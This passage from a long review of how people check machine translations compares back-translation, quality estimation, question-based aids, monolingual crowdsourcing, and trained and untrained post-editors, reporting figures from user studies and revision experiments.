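| A painkiller that causes drowsiness | Moderate | 71% | 43% |
| Painkillers to avoid | Mild | 31% | 23% |

The labels explain much of the difference. Of the nine translations that posed at least a moderate risk, the software labelled two as consistent with the source and five as retaining most of its meaning. "Most of the meaning" sounds reassuring even if the missing part is the dose. The epilepsy sentence got the lowest label, and most of the doctors who saw that label withheld the translation.

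The doctors with back-translations caught more harmful errors, but their overall score barely improved because they did worse than the other group on adequate translations. They were probably rejecting good translations over harmless differences in wording, as also happens with human back-translation. Withholding a good translation in an emergency department can also harm the patient, who may go home with nothing to read. Mehandru and colleagues suggest combining the two aids.

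The doctors preferred quality estimation to back-translation, although quality estimation missed more of the dangerous errors. When asked how confident they would be using each tool in clinical work, they rated quality estimation 2.6 out of 5 and back-translation 1.6.

### Comparing four kinds of help

Ki and colleagues first tested AskQE without human users. They had a language model plant errors in correct translations of English texts about COVID-19, in five languages. AskQE's average score was 0.82 for translations with a spelling mistake and 0.50 for those with an altered meaning. The gap was much smaller on real machine translations of biomedical texts, where the score was 0.74 for harmless errors and 0.69 for critical ones. In a simulation, software accepted or rejected each translation. Its decisions matched professional evaluators' judgments 76% of the time when based on AskQE, and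 69% when based on the similarity between the source and the back-translation. AskQE often missed changes of degree, such as "small" becoming "very small".

The same researchers then tested the questions on people. *Should I Share this Translation?* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025) asked English speakers with little or no Spanish whether a Spanish translation of COVID-19 information was safe to share with a neighbour or needed a bilingual person to check it. The 72 participants whose answers counted each judged 20 translations, half of them safe, first without help and then with one of four aids. The aids were highlights, back-translation, a table of questions and answers, and a language model's short written assessment of the translation.

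Without help, participants correctly judged 73% of the safe translations but only 51% of the faulty ones, which is no better than chance. The aids changed these rates to different degrees.

| Aid | All translations, before | All translations, after | Safe ones, after | Faulty ones, after | Correct decisions changed to wrong ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error highlights | 59% | 65% | 75% | 55% | 10% |
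| Written assessment | 63% | 69% | 71% | 68% | 13% |
| Back-translation | 60% | 72% | 81% | 62% | 7% |
| Questions and answers | 66% | 77% | 85% | 69% | 8% |

The last column gives changed decisions as a share of all decisions. The question-table group had the highest final accuracy, but it was also the most accurate before it got any help. Back-translation improved accuracy slightly more (11 percentage points), and the two groups' final results did not differ significantly. The improvement from highlights was too small to rule out chance. One participant called them useless because they didn't show what the highlighted Spanish words meant.

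Participants would still have shared 31% of the faulty translations when they used the question table and 38% when they used back-translation. These aids help someone who would otherwise have to guess, but they do not replace a bilingual reader when a mistake could hurt somebody.

People rated the written assessments and back-translation equally helpful, at 4.39 out of 5, even though the assessments more often led them to abandon a correct decision. One participant wrote, "Gave me the answers. I don't know Spanish". A reader who knows no Spanish can't check such an assessment, but can compare a back-translation with the original. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) describes a similar problem outside translation, citing earlier experiments in which language models' explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers.

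Better decisions and greater confidence coincided more in this experiment than in the hotel-form study. On a confidence-weighted score from −1 to 1, back-translation raised the average from 0.19 to 0.39. One likely reason is that the tasks differed. Ki and colleagues asked people to sort good translations from bad in a set where half were bad, while Zouhar and colleagues asked them to improve translations that were mostly good. An aid can help someone decide that a translation needs checking without helping them fix it.

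### When a system undoes its own mistake

If one system translates in both directions, it can make a mistake in the translation and undo it when translating back, so the writer sees a perfect match. The system may have learned a wrong pair of words and use it both ways, as human translators sometimes do. Or the return translation may replace something odd with the usual wording for that kind of text. For example, if a French leaflet contains a small error, a model trained on thousands of leaflets may still produce the usual English sentence.

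How much a match is worth depends on how often this happens. Let $e$ be the share of sentences with an error, $m$ the share of those errors that come back looking right, and $f$ the share of correct translations that come back looking wrong. The chance that a sentence contains an error even though it came back looking right is

$$\frac{e\,m}{e\,m + (1-e)(1-f)}$$

Suppose 5% of translated sentences contain an error, and 20% of correct translations look wrong when translated back. If 10% of the sentences with errors look right when translated back, a match with the original lowers the chance of an error from 5% to 0.7%. If 35% look right, the chance is 2.3%, and if 70% do, it is 4.4%, so the comparison is hardly worth making. At 80%, sentences with errors look right as often as correct ones do, so a match is no evidence that the translation is correct.

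In *INVAR-Agri*, Oksanen (2026) planted 5,332 errors in existing translations of operator manuals for farm machinery in 24 languages, for example by changing 30 hours to 300, "switch off" to "switch on", or "must" to "should". A small language model then translated the altered sentences back into English. The back-translations revealed 87% of the errors, excluding those that removed a condition such as "after cleaning".

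Oksanen then trained the model on other manuals from the same manufacturer, as a company might do to improve its translations. The back-translations scored better on the usual automatic measures, but they now revealed only 67% of the errors. For errors that weakened "must" to "should" or "may", the figure fell from 94% to 30%. The model had learned the usual wording of these manuals, and much of the test text appeared in the manuals it had trained on. It often restored the original instruction, although its prompt included the words "Do not correct, complete or improve the content."

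The model had not made these errors itself, so translating back with a different system would not necessarily have helped. A different system helps most when the error comes from a peculiarity of the first, such as a wrong word pair that the second has not learned. It helps less if both have learned to treat the same sentence as likely. It doesn't help at all when the error disappears in English. For example, if the German *depressiv* is used for an everyday low mood, any competent system will translate it back as "depressed".

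None of the user studies directly compared using one system for both directions with using two. Mehandru and colleagues used Google Translate in both directions, and the doctors still caught most of the dangerous errors, so translating back with the same system does not hide every error. In the Spanish experiment, the researchers planted errors in human translations and used Google Translate only to produce the English, so the shared-error problem hardly arose. Those results may therefore make back-translation look more reliable than it is in everyday use, where one system usually translates in both directions.

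Ki and colleagues argue in their AskQE paper that a good system is unlikely to hide errors and is more likely to add new ones, which would only make the user too cautious. A study of more recent models partly supports this argument. In *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026) had language models translate English texts through a chain of four languages and back into English. Models prompted to translate faithfully tended to reproduce awkward phrasing instead of tidying it up. Six models' round-trip scores correlated at 0.94 with their ratings from users of a public comparison site.

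That is good evidence that round trips can rank models, but a doctor needs to know whether one particular sentence is right, and even the best of six models can get it wrong. The study's results also depended heavily on the language. With the strongest model, 97% of texts passed after a trip through widely used languages, but only 59% did when the chain included languages such as Amharic or Quechua. For the second-best model, the figure was 32%.

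Users can also spoil the test by accident. If someone asks a chatbot for a translation and then types "now translate that back" in the same conversation, the model can use the original text. *M-GATE* (2026), another round-trip test of language models, avoids this by having the model translate back in a separate request with no context.

### Letting software read both texts

A language model can also compare the source and the translation directly, without translating back into English. This could reveal that *depressiv* sounds like a diagnosis. Oksanen trained a second copy of the small model to do this, using correct translations and translations with planted errors. Training raised the share of errors the checker caught, excluding missing conditions, from 22% to 90%. The errors it caught after training included nearly all the weakened obligations that the trained back-translator had hidden.

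It was worse at changed units, such as newtons in place of newton metres, and caught only 62% of them. A simple program that compared numbers and units caught these, but it also flagged harmless differences in how languages write numbers and units. A writer can do part of this check without software, since someone who knows no Finnish can still recognise 300 in a Finnish sentence.

The checker flagged 3.4% of the manufacturer's unaltered translations. Oksanen read a sample of the flagged Finnish sentences and found that most of the alarms were false. The experiment had no users, and nobody has yet shown how English-speaking engineers would respond to such alarms. It also used a very small model, and much larger ones are now available. The AI evaluator described in *Beyond Prompts* marks errors as well as expert raters do, which suggests that a direct check could now be far better than the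 aids in the user studies. The writer would then have to decide whether to believe the checker, a decision that participants got wrong with the written assessments.

### Two groups and no bilingual

Another approach brings in people who can read the translation but not the original. *Translation by iterative collaboration between monolingual users* (Hu, Bederson and Resnik, 2010) presents MonoTrans, a website where speakers of the two languages passed a text back and forth through machine translation. In its successor, MonoTrans2, target-language speakers marked phrases they couldn't understand and rewrote the machine's draft so that it made sense. Source-language speakers explained the marked phrases in other words, or with pictures and web links. Software translated these explanations for the target-language speakers, and translated the edited versions back so that the source-language speakers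 could vote on them.

Machine translation was still clumsy when Hu, Bederson and colleagues (2011) tried MonoTrans2 on children's books. Two bilingual evaluators both gave full marks for fluency and accuracy to 68% of its sentences, compared with 10% of Google Translate's. Children's books have short sentences and plenty of context, and the participants had time to ask about anything unclear.

Emergency messages were harder. They may be badly spelled and mention places the reader has never heard of, and the sender may not be available to explain them. *The Value of Monolingual Crowdsourcing in a Real-World Translation Scenario* (Hu, Resnik and colleagues, 2011) tested the system on Haitian Creole text messages in a simulation of disaster relief. The system translated 38% of the sentences well, compared with 25% for Google Translate.

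Unlike the other aids, MonoTrans gave the writer a reader who could say that a sentence made no sense. A patient could do the same for a doctor by explaining the instructions back in their own words, with software translating the reply. But the patient would not question a fluent error such as "two hours after the meal", and the doctor would notice it only if the patient repeated the instruction and the translation of the reply preserved the mistake.

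### What the writer still has to know

With back-translation or questions, the writer must decide which differences matter. In the discharge instructions, the Chinese translation of "epilepsy with breakthrough seizures" meant something like "seizure of seizure". A doctor would see that this difference matters, but a receptionist sending the same instructions might not. Subject knowledge helps the writer for the same reason it helps a monolingual post-editor, but the writer also knows what the text was supposed to say.

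Comparing two texts is itself difficult when the writing is complex. In *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) showed 306 people source texts beside prepared translations, some easier to read and others more faithful. People rated the faithful versions higher for simple stories, but their ratings did not reliably differ for literary and philosophical prose, even though the faithful versions kept more of the content. The participants gave only an overall rating, so some may have noticed the losses and not minded them. Still, a writer who compares a long contract with its back-translation could easily miss a lost exception. Separate questions may help by drawing attention to one fact at a time, if one of the software's questions covers the exception.

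The doctors in Mehandru and colleagues' study most wanted a simple indication of whether a translation was correct, along with the location and medical type of any errors. A yes-or-no answer would be quick to use, but it would leave the decision to software that the doctor cannot check.

Writers can also prevent some errors by fixing the source text before translating it. The epilepsy sentence recommended a one-week "clonazepam bridge", meaning a short course of one drug while others take effect, and the Chinese translation contained the meaningless "Clonazepam-am-bridge". The antibiotics sentence began "Please START taking and Doxycycline", which is ungrammatical even in English. A doctor who had written "Take clonazepam for one week" would have given the machine less to mistranslate and found the back-translation easier to judge.

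## Bilingual non-translators and professional translators as post-editors

Someone who reads both languages can check and correct a draft by comparing it with the source, without back-translations or warning labels. Many organisations already employ such people, for example engineers who write reports in English or nurses who grew up with two languages. Professional translators cost extra, so it matters whether they catch errors that other bilinguals miss. The museum visitors with good Spanish could tell right translations from wrong ones, but they judged single short sentences, whereas a post-editor has to stay alert through hundreds of words and rewrite the parts that are wrong.

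### What a fair comparison needs

Suppose a hospital wants to know who should post-edit its patient leaflets. It could run an experiment with four bilingual groups, made up of nurses, medical translators, translators of novels and accountants. The nurses and medical translators know the subject, both groups of translators are trained in translation, and the accountants have neither advantage. The groups should have the same level of French and English, or the experiment might only measure who reads French best.

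Everyone should correct the same draft of the leaflet, with the same dictionaries and the same amount of time. The scorers should not know who edited which version, and they should include a nurse as well as a translator, since a translator might overlook a wrong drug term and mark down a clumsy phrase that patients would understand. Each group should also translate another leaflet from scratch. If the trained groups did better by the same margin on that task, their advantage might come from writing better French or English rather than from checking better.

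Real experiments usually compare only two groups. If the hospital tested just the nurses and the translators of novels, the gap between their scores would be roughly

$$\text{gap} = a - b$$

where $a$ is what subject knowledge adds to a score and $b$ is what translation training adds. A gap of zero could mean that neither matters, or that both matter a great deal and cancel out.

### Ten engineers and ten translators

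*Postediting Machine Translation Output and Its Revision* (Temizöz, 2013) compared ten engineers from car factories in Turkey with ten professional translators. They all corrected the same 482-word Turkish draft, which Google Translate, then a statistical system, had produced from an English text about dismantling old vehicles. None of the translators had training in engineering. The engineers were not translators by trade, but nine of the ten had to translate something at work, from emails to technical documents.

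Temizöz compared the results with a reference translation made jointly by a translator and an engineer, and counted errors using the LISA QA Model, an industry scheme. Like the raw MQM score, it gives one point for a minor error and five for a major one. The pass mark was 75%. Temizöz scored every text twice, first counting every occurrence of a repeated error and then counting only the first. Temizöz also ran the analysis both with all twenty people and without the two lowest scorers in each group.

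| Counting rule | People | Translators | Engineers | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every repeat counts | All 20 | 61.3% | 75.6% | 0.064 |
| Every repeat counts | 16 | 65.6% | 81.5% | 0.034 |
| Each error counts once | All 20 | 89.3% | 90.7% | 0.47 |
| Each error counts once | 16 | 91.2% | 91.8% | 0.73 |

The last column gives the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the two groups were equally good. The engineers did significantly better in only one of the four analyses, using the usual threshold of 0.05.

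That analysis depends on excluding four people whom Temizöz chose after seeing the scores. The two translators had three to five years' experience and no translation degree. The two engineers had three to five years' experience, did not translate technical texts at work, and were metallurgists, while the other engineers were mechanical or electrical. Temizöz kept another engineer who scored almost as badly (53.3%), had equally little experience and did no translation at all, because his degree was in electrical engineering. The traits used to exclude people could plausibly explain low scores, but someone who looks for shared traits among the lowest scorers will usually find some, so the 0.034 is weaker evidence than it appears.

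### One word, about thirty times

The English text explained how to "deploy" the pyrotechnic devices in a scrapped car, which means setting off small explosive charges. Google had translated the verb as *dağıtmak*, "to scatter", instead of *patlatmak*, "to explode". The word recurs throughout the text, and in the pilot study Temizöz traced a translator's 29 major terminology errors to this one mistake.

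If a post-editor leaves a major error that occurs $r$ times in a text of $N$ words, the score falls by

$$100 \times \frac{5r}{N}$$

percentage points. With 29 occurrences in 482 words, that is 30 points, enough on its own to fail the text. If the error counts once, it costs one point.

Of the twenty people, eight translators and four engineers finished with between 24 and 35 major terminology errors each, and the rest had five or fewer. The translators therefore had four more people with high error counts than the engineers did. At about 30 points each, those four lower the translators' average by 12 points, which is most of the 14-point gap between the groups. Under the other rule, the people with high error counts lose only about a point each, and the gap nearly disappears. If profession made no difference, a split at least as uneven as eight against four would still occur about one time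 in six.

Companies use both rules. Temizöz cites the translation researcher Sharon O'Brien, who compared eleven evaluation schemes. Only three had a rule for repeated errors, and two of those ruled out counting them. Counting the error once seems fairer for measuring a post-editor's ability, because the post-editor misunderstood one word, not 29. But it is too lenient for measuring the quality of the finished text. "Deploy" was the central instruction, and a mechanic who read "scatter" would have been just as misled if the word had appeared only once. Classing the error as critical would have reflected that without counting repeats.

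Knowing the subject helped with this word, but being an engineer was not enough. All six engineers with at least nine years' experience passed when every repeat counted, and the four with less experience all failed. The six also translated technical documents at work, so they may have learned the Turkish terms from translating as much as from engineering. The only translators who passed were the two who listed technical texts among those they usually translated.

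The translators tried to make up for what they didn't know by looking things up. They spent almost eleven minutes on this on average, against less than three for the engineers, though the groups did not differ significantly in total time. One translator looked up "deployment" in an online dictionary three times in a row and still finished with 26 major terminology errors. A general dictionary lists several meanings of a word, and choosing between them requires some idea of what happens to the device.

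### When they revised each other's work

In the second half of the experiment, each engineer revised a translator's version and that translator revised the engineer's. When Temizöz counted every repetition of an error, the engineers raised the translators' average from 61.3% to 81.1%, a significant improvement, and the translators raised the engineers' average from 75.6% to 79.7%. The two sets of finished texts were therefore about equally good. When she counted each error only once, the engineers' revision no longer brought a significant improvement.

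The engineers' larger contribution depends heavily on how the participants were paired. All four engineers who had left a long run of terminology errors passed their texts to translators who had done the same, and the errors remained. The two translators who had avoided such a run received texts from engineers who had also avoided it, so they had no such run to correct. The experiment therefore could not show whether a translator who knew the right word would have corrected an engineer's text.

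The revisers of the translators' eight faulty versions were more varied. Four versions went to engineers who had avoided the problem in their own post-editing, and they removed it. The other four went to engineers who had not avoided it. After revision, three of these texts still had at least 26 major terminology errors, and the fourth had 13. A second checker of either profession helped when they knew something the first did not.

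Four translators who had missed the term in their own post-editing kept the correct word when an engineer had already supplied it. They may have recognised it as right or had no reason to question it. Either way, having at least one person involved who knows the term matters more than the order of work for this kind of error.

### How quickly lecturers can post-edit

*Comparison of post-editing productivity between professional translators and lay users* (Aranberri, Labaka and colleagues, 2014) compared six professional translators with five lecturers and a postdoctoral researcher from the computer science faculty of the University of the Basque Country. Each participant translated one text of about 1,200 words from English into Basque from scratch and post-edited a statistical system's Basque draft of another. One text contained descriptions of computer science courses, which the university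 staff knew well, and the other contained popular science articles.

| Change in words per hour with the draft | Translators | University staff |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science courses | +28% | +45% |
| Popular science articles | +6% | −19% |
| Both texts | +18% | +12% |

Aranberri and colleagues conclude that the staff seemed to benefit more from the drafts, but that is true only of the text in their own field. The staff's 19% loss on the science articles is also uncertain, because only three staff members translated those articles from scratch, and one of them worked at 567 words an hour, almost twice as fast as the other two. Without that person, the loss becomes a gain of about 4%.

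The staff averaged 434 words an hour with the drafts and the translators about 414, so the untrained staff were at least not slower. One staff member who post-edited the unfamiliar articles said she could not tell whether the draft's terms were correct and had to look them up anyway. People who know the subject can recognize a correct term immediately, which probably explains some of the time saved.

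The experiment does not show whether the staff's texts were any good, because nobody assessed their quality. Aranberri and colleagues calculated automatic scores, but these compared the machine's draft with the participants' texts. The scores show that the staff kept much more of the computer science draft than the translators did. The staff may have recognised which parts were usable, as Aranberri and colleagues suggest, or they may have left errors a translator would have corrected. Counting the errors in the finished texts would have helped show which explanation was right.

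Participants' opinions can't replace measurement either. One professional gave the draft the lowest possible rating for helpfulness but worked 49% faster with it than when translating from scratch, though the two texts were different.

### Trained, untrained and inexperienced

A thesis from Macquarie University, *Differences in the process and products of translation and post-editing*, comes closer to isolating the effect of training by comparing advanced trainee translators with untrained bilinguals, all working between English and Chinese. Both groups translated some texts and post-edited others while saying their thoughts aloud. The groups behaved somewhat differently when translating, but not significantly differently when post-editing.

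Raters nevertheless gave the trainees' work a higher average score on every text, in both tasks, although some untrained bilinguals did better than some trainees. The trainees also scored higher when they had no draft to check, so their advantage may come from general skill with the two languages. Their higher post-editing average is still useful to someone choosing a post-editor, but it does not show that training taught them to notice errors.

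Moorkens and O'Brien (2015), in *Post-Editing Evaluations*, compared nine professional English–German translators, who had an average of 11 years' experience, with 35 undergraduate translation students. Both groups corrected a statistical system's translations of helpdesk texts for security software. The professionals worked through about 1,400 words an hour and the students about 560.

The students also changed slightly less of the draft and left more errors in it. One kept *tut mit leid*, a misspelling of the German for "I'm sorry" that every professional corrected. Moorkens and O'Brien give examples like this but no error counts, because they mainly wanted to know which group made better research participants. The professionals regularly handled similar texts and the students had no experience of the subject, so subject knowledge may explain part of the difference. Few students finished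 in the time they had, which was about half an hour.

In *Investigating post-editing*, Stasimioti and Sosoni (2021) examined every edit that ten experienced and ten novice translators made to neural machine translations. In March 2018, the translators corrected Google's Greek versions of two short English educational texts, one about social change and the other about hormones. The experienced translators had worked for more than five years and the novices for three at most. Most people in both groups had a translation degree, so the comparison concerns practice more than schooling. Nine of the experienced translators, but none of the novices, had done post-editing before.

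A professional translator then went through the texts word by word and decided where the draft had needed a change and whether the change was right.

| What happened to each word | Experienced | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Needed a change and got the right one | 17.7% | 11.1% |
| Needed a change and got a wrong one | 2.2% | 3.1% |
| Needed a change and got none | 7.7% | 12.1% |
| Needed no change but got a harmless one | 5.7% | 3.1% |
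| Needed no change and got a wrong one | 1.9% | 2.6% |
| Needed no change and got none | 64.9% | 68.1% |

The first three rows add up to the share of words that needed a change. The experienced translators corrected 64% of those words and the novices 42%. The experienced translators were also faster, taking about seven minutes a text against nearly nine, but they over-edited more, despite instructions to keep as much of the draft as possible and make no stylistic changes.

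The single annotator was an experienced translator and may have shared the experienced group's idea of what needed changing, which would make the novices look worse. Stasimioti and Sosoni also barred dictionaries and the internet, because looking away from the screen would have disrupted their eye-tracking. Novices might have closed some of the gap with a dictionary, although extra searching did not close the gap for Temizöz's translators.

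Professionals and students do not differ on every measure. Stasimioti and Sosoni note that Nitzke's twelve professionals and twelve students took about the same time and typed about the same amount. But time and typing are poor measures of checking, because a post-editor who leaves errors alone can be quick and type very little.

### A university website in nine languages

Volunteers and low-paid helpers can also share a post-editing job, so that one person corrects what another has missed. Tatsumi, Aikawa and colleagues (2012), in *How Good Is Crowd Post-Editing?*, tried this at Toyohashi University of Technology in Japan. Twenty-one foreign students corrected Microsoft's translations of the university's English website into their own languages, nine in all. Each student worked for 30 hours for a small payment. None were professional translators, but they knew the university well.

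Students could see and change one another's edits. In a Spanish sentence about showing a table to "the banker" before sending money, the first student corrected the grammar around *banquero*. The next edit replaced that word with *empleado del banco* ("bank employee"), the person a student would meet at the counter.

Tatsumi and colleagues then took 567 sentences that students had edited in all four of the best-covered languages. Professional translators saw the machine translation and every student edit in random order and picked the version that best conveyed the meaning, or wrote their own if none was right.

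| Professional's choice | Chinese | Indonesian | Spanish | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The last student edit | 68% | 64% | 46% | 59% |
| An earlier student edit | 15% | 6% | 27% | 12% |
| The machine's draft | 10% | 7% | 9% | 4% |
| None, so a new version | 7% | 22% | 18% | 25% |

The professionals accepted one of the existing versions for at least three-quarters of the sentences in every language. The sentences they had to rewrite were longer on average. In Spanish, for example, they averaged 19 words, compared with 14 for the rest. The students produced changes that a professional could often prefer to the draft, whereas the crowd workers only rated translations and gave nearly all of them the same score.

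More editing did not reliably improve the translations. When three students had edited a sentence, the professionals chose an earlier version slightly more often than the last one in every language except Vietnamese. In 4% to 10% of cases they preferred the machine's draft to all the students' versions, so some students had made an acceptable sentence worse. A website that automatically publishes the latest edit would have shown readers the worse version in all those cases.

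Isahara (2013), in *クラウドソーシング後編集* ("Crowdsourced post-editing"), states the project's hypothesis that native speakers who know the field can together produce translations as understandable as those of professionals who don't, and at a low cost. The website experiment did not test the comparison with professionals, because no professionals post-edited the same drafts. A professional unfamiliar with the university might also have needed correcting on 7% of the sentences, or on 25%. The differences between languages are also hard to interpret, because the students, draft quality and judges were different for each language.

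### Which errors training catches

Temizöz's figures are the most useful for comparing types of error because they include both trained translators and people from another profession. The averages below count each repeated error once and combine minor and major errors.

| Errors left per text | Translators | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or imprecise terms | 7.3 | 4.2 |
| Misunderstandings of the source | 2.1 | 1.8 |
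| Omissions, additions and similar slips | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| Grammar, spelling and punctuation | 11.4 | 14.2 |
| Inconsistency | 2.1 | 2.3 |

Subject knowledge substitutes for training most clearly in terminology. The engineers left significantly fewer minor terminology errors under both counting rules. The monolingual expert who edited a French research paper had a similar advantage, but the engineers could also read the source, so they did not have to guess what a strange term meant. One of the staff in the Basque Country could not trust the draft's terms because the subject was unfamiliar. A present-day system with a good glossary might translate "deploy" correctly, which would remove the error that contributed most to the difference between Temizöz's two groups.

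Translators may do better on language. Most of the engineers left the misspelling *atesleme* in the draft, while the translators usually corrected it to *ateşleme*, the Turkish for "ignition". When the four lowest scorers were removed and every repeat of an error was counted, the translators had about half as many minor language errors as the engineers, a significant difference. The difference was no longer significant when each error was counted only once. Stasimioti and Sosoni cite a similar pattern from Carl and Buch-Kromann (2010), in which 12 professionals and 12 students translated into Danish from scratch. The two groups were equally accurate, but the professionals wrote more fluently and worked faster.

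The tablet leaflet's "after" belongs with misunderstandings of the source, where Temizöz found no benefit from being a translator. Some translators turned a "pyrotechnic device multiplug", a plug that belongs to the device, into a "multi-pin pyrotechnic device", which doesn't exist. Temizöz had expected professionals to avoid such errors because they come from misreading the English, not from ignorance of cars. The translators were also more likely to reread their finished text, but they left about as many omissions as the engineers. Any routine that training gives translators for comparing every detail with the source produced no visible advantage here.

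The Greek results suggest that practice can help people find more of a draft's errors. But Stasimioti and Sosoni did not publish separate totals for errors of meaning and errors of language, so the experienced translators' lead could come mostly from finding errors in grammar and word forms. The study also doesn't show how well bilinguals with no translation training would do, because most of the novices had a translation degree.

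A comparison between groups of ten can detect only large differences. With each error counted once, Temizöz's engineers were 1.4 points ahead, but the 95% confidence interval calculated from the individual scores runs from a 2.7-point lead for the translators to a 5.5-point lead for the engineers. A major error lowers the score by about one point in a text this long, so the data are compatible with either profession leaving several fewer serious errors than the other.

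A standard formula gives the number of people needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of $d$ points:

$$n \approx \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\, s^2}{d^2}$$

Here $s$ is the typical spread of scores within a group, about 4.35 points in Temizöz's experiment. Detecting a true gap of three points would take about 33 translators and 33 engineers, and detecting one of 1.43 points would take about 145 of each. They would also need to edit several texts, because with only one, a single word like "deploy" could still decide the result.

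## What trained people miss when the draft is already written

Even professional translators, who could have produced the translation themselves, overlook serious errors in a finished draft. In *Smarter edits?* (van Tellingen, Ranka and colleagues, 2026), eight experienced Dutch freelancers corrected news and biomedical texts that a language model had translated from English. The researchers had planted two critical errors in each 200-word text, such as a wrong negation or a serious omission. The translators could see the English and had no time limit, but without software to help them, they fixed only 62.5% of the planted errors.

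A post-editor can read a fluent draft, find nothing odd in it and move on without reading the source, whereas a translator who starts from a blank page has to read the source to write anything.

### Leaving errors in and putting them in

Under-editing and over-editing each cover more than one outcome. Researchers who study revision distinguish six outcomes, and Li and Daems (2025) use the same six in *Does the perceived source of a translation (NMT vs. HT) impact student revision quality?* The examples below apply these outcomes to the tablet leaflet, where the French has *avant le repas*.

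| Draft | Edited version | Researchers' term |
|---|---|---|
| two hours after the meal | two hours before the meal | Necessary change |
| two hours after the meal | two hours after the meal | Missed necessary change |
| two hours after the meal | two hours after eating | Underrevision |
| two hours before the meal | within two hours of the meal | Overrevision |
| two hours before the meal | two hours prior to the meal | Hyperrevision |
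| To take two hours before meal | Take two hours before the meal | Necessary change |
| two hours before the meal | two hours before you eat | Improvement, if the client wants plain English |

Under-editing includes missing a needed change and making a change that leaves the sentence wrong. Unnecessary changes count as over-editing whether they are harmless, like "prior to", or harmful, like "within two hours of".

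Post-editors can cancel out much of their useful work by making unnecessary changes that harm the translation. In *Meaning-Making Process and Error Dynamics in ChatGPT-Mediated Translation*, Mihalache and Varela Salinas (2026) had 20 Spanish translation students correct ChatGPT's translation of a 127-word German news item about inflation. The students had 45 minutes and could use dictionaries. The researchers then compared the German text, the drafts and the edited texts, and recorded 132 instances of the following kinds.

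| What the student did | Instances | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected a ChatGPT error | 37 | 28.0% |
| Left a ChatGPT error | 23 | 17.4% |
| Replaced a ChatGPT error with another error | 7 | 5.3% |
| Replaced correct wording with an error | 28 | 21.2% |
| Replaced correct wording with other correct wording | 37 | 28.0% |

By this count, the drafts contained 67 errors and the edited texts 58. The students corrected 37 errors but introduced 28 where the draft was right, so the total fell by only nine.

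The students corrected 10 of 17 terminology errors but only 3 of 12 tense errors. Where German uses its perfect tense, a translator into Spanish has to choose between two past tenses, depending partly on when the event happened. Either can look natural in a single sentence, so the student has to check the dates in the article.

The students' German was only about intermediate level, so they may have missed some errors because they misunderstood the source, not because the draft misled them. The count also leaves out eight of the students, since all 132 instances came from the other twelve. Mihalache and Varela Salinas say the eight made only correct and necessary changes, but those changes should then have appeared in the table as corrected errors. All the students had similar drafts, generated with the same prompt, so it is unlikely that eight of the drafts had no errors.

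### Which text to read first

In psychology, anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer offered. A post-editor who has just read "after the meal" may glance at the French expecting "after" and miss *avant* ("before"). Reading the French first might prevent that, but it can also make a muddled translation seem clearer than it is.

Brian Mossop, who wrote a widely used handbook on revision, recommends reading each sentence of the translation before its source. He argues that the source's wording interferes with a reviser's judgment of the target language. A reviser who starts with the whole translation also sees it as its users will.

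Ipsen and Dam (2016), in *Translation Revision*, found some support for this advice. They gave nine people, all final-semester translation students or recent graduates, a 514-word Danish translation of a Spanish mobile phone advertisement. The translation contained 45 errors, some of them planted. The researchers recorded the participants' screens and interviewed them afterwards. Those who found the most errors all started from the Danish, though their methods otherwise varied. Those who started from the Spanish found the fewest.

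The participants chose their own methods, so the better revisers may simply have preferred to start with the translation. The text also had an error about every eleven words, and the researchers' list of error types included spelling, punctuation and style, which a reader can find by reading only the Danish. The advantage of starting with the translation might be smaller in a fluent machine draft with two or three errors of meaning.

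In 2005 the Canadian researchers Brunette, Gagnon and Hine expected that an experienced reviser who knew the subject could improve a translation without comparing it with the original. They had translators revise 23 translations with and without the source. They concluded that reading the translation alone was "an irrational practice, even less helpful than no revision", according to Robert's *La relecture unilingue* ("Monolingual rereading", 2014). Revisers who were used to comparing texts seemed to lose their judgment without a source. Ipsen and Dam add that revisers left many errors and introduced new ones under both methods, although they introduced fewer when they read only the translation.

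Robert had 16 professional revisers each correct four comparable translations, using a different procedure for each. In one procedure, they read only the translation, consulting the source when something looked doubtful. In another, they compared the two texts throughout. In the other two, they did both, in opposite orders. Reading the translation alone was faster than either combination but significantly worse in revision quality and errors detected. It was not significantly worse or faster than comparing the texts once.

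*Selecting a translation revision procedure* (Robert and Van Waes, 2014) appears to report the same research. According to Ipsen and Dam's summary, however, reading the translation alone was worse than all three other procedures, including the single comparison. The two accounts may rest on different analyses, and with only 16 people, a moderate difference can be statistically significant in one test but not in another. In both accounts, skipping the comparison did not save a significant amount of time, so a reviser who can read the source has little reason to skip it. The case for reading twice is less clear, because two readings take longer and revisers might have done as well by spending the extra time on one slow comparison.

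All of these texts were human translations. A fluent machine draft would give a reviser fewer reasons to consult the source.

### Whether better drafts lead to better translations

If post-editors caught every error, the quality of the draft would affect only how long they took. Sanchez-Torron and Koehn (2016), in *Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editor Productivity*, tested this by building nine statistical systems of decreasing quality. They trained the best on 14.7 million pairs of English and Spanish sentences and each of the others on half as many as the one before, down to 57,000 for the weakest. Nine professionals then corrected news texts to full quality, each working on drafts from all nine systems.

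The researchers scored each edited sentence with a version of MQM and set the pass mark at 95%. At that mark, any sentence of normal length fails if it has one major error. The table shows three of the nine systems. BLEU is an automatic score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation's wording matches a human reference.

| System | BLEU | Editing time per word | Sentences that failed after editing | Major errors left per 1,000 words |
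|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 30.4 | 4.1 seconds | 11% | 1.7 |
| Sixth | 27.9 | 4.4 seconds | 7% | 1.0 |
| Weakest | 24.9 | 5.0 seconds | 24% | 4.8 |

The weakest drafts took the longest to edit and still led to the worst translations. But final quality did not fall steadily from the best system to the weakest, since the sixth system's drafts led to the best translations. The only statistically significant difference in pass rates was between the sixth system and the ninth. Although the statistical drafts were clumsy, practically all the major errors that professionals left were errors of accuracy, mostly mistranslations.

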